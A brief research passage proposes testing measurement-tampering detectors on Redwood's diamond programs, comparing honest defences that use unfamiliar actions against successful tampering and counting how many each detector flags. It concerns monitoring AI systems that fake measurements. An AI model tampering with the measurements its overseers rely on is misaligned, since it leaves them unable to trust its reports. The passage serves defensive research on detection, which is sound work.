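Researchers could at least use Redwood's diamond programs to test directly whether detectors flag honest defences that use new actions. They could select programs in which the diamond survives only because the protector used an action absent from the trusted set, and compare them with examples of successful tampering that use the same number of unfamiliar actions. They would then set the threshold on trusted examples and count how many of the new defences each detector flags.
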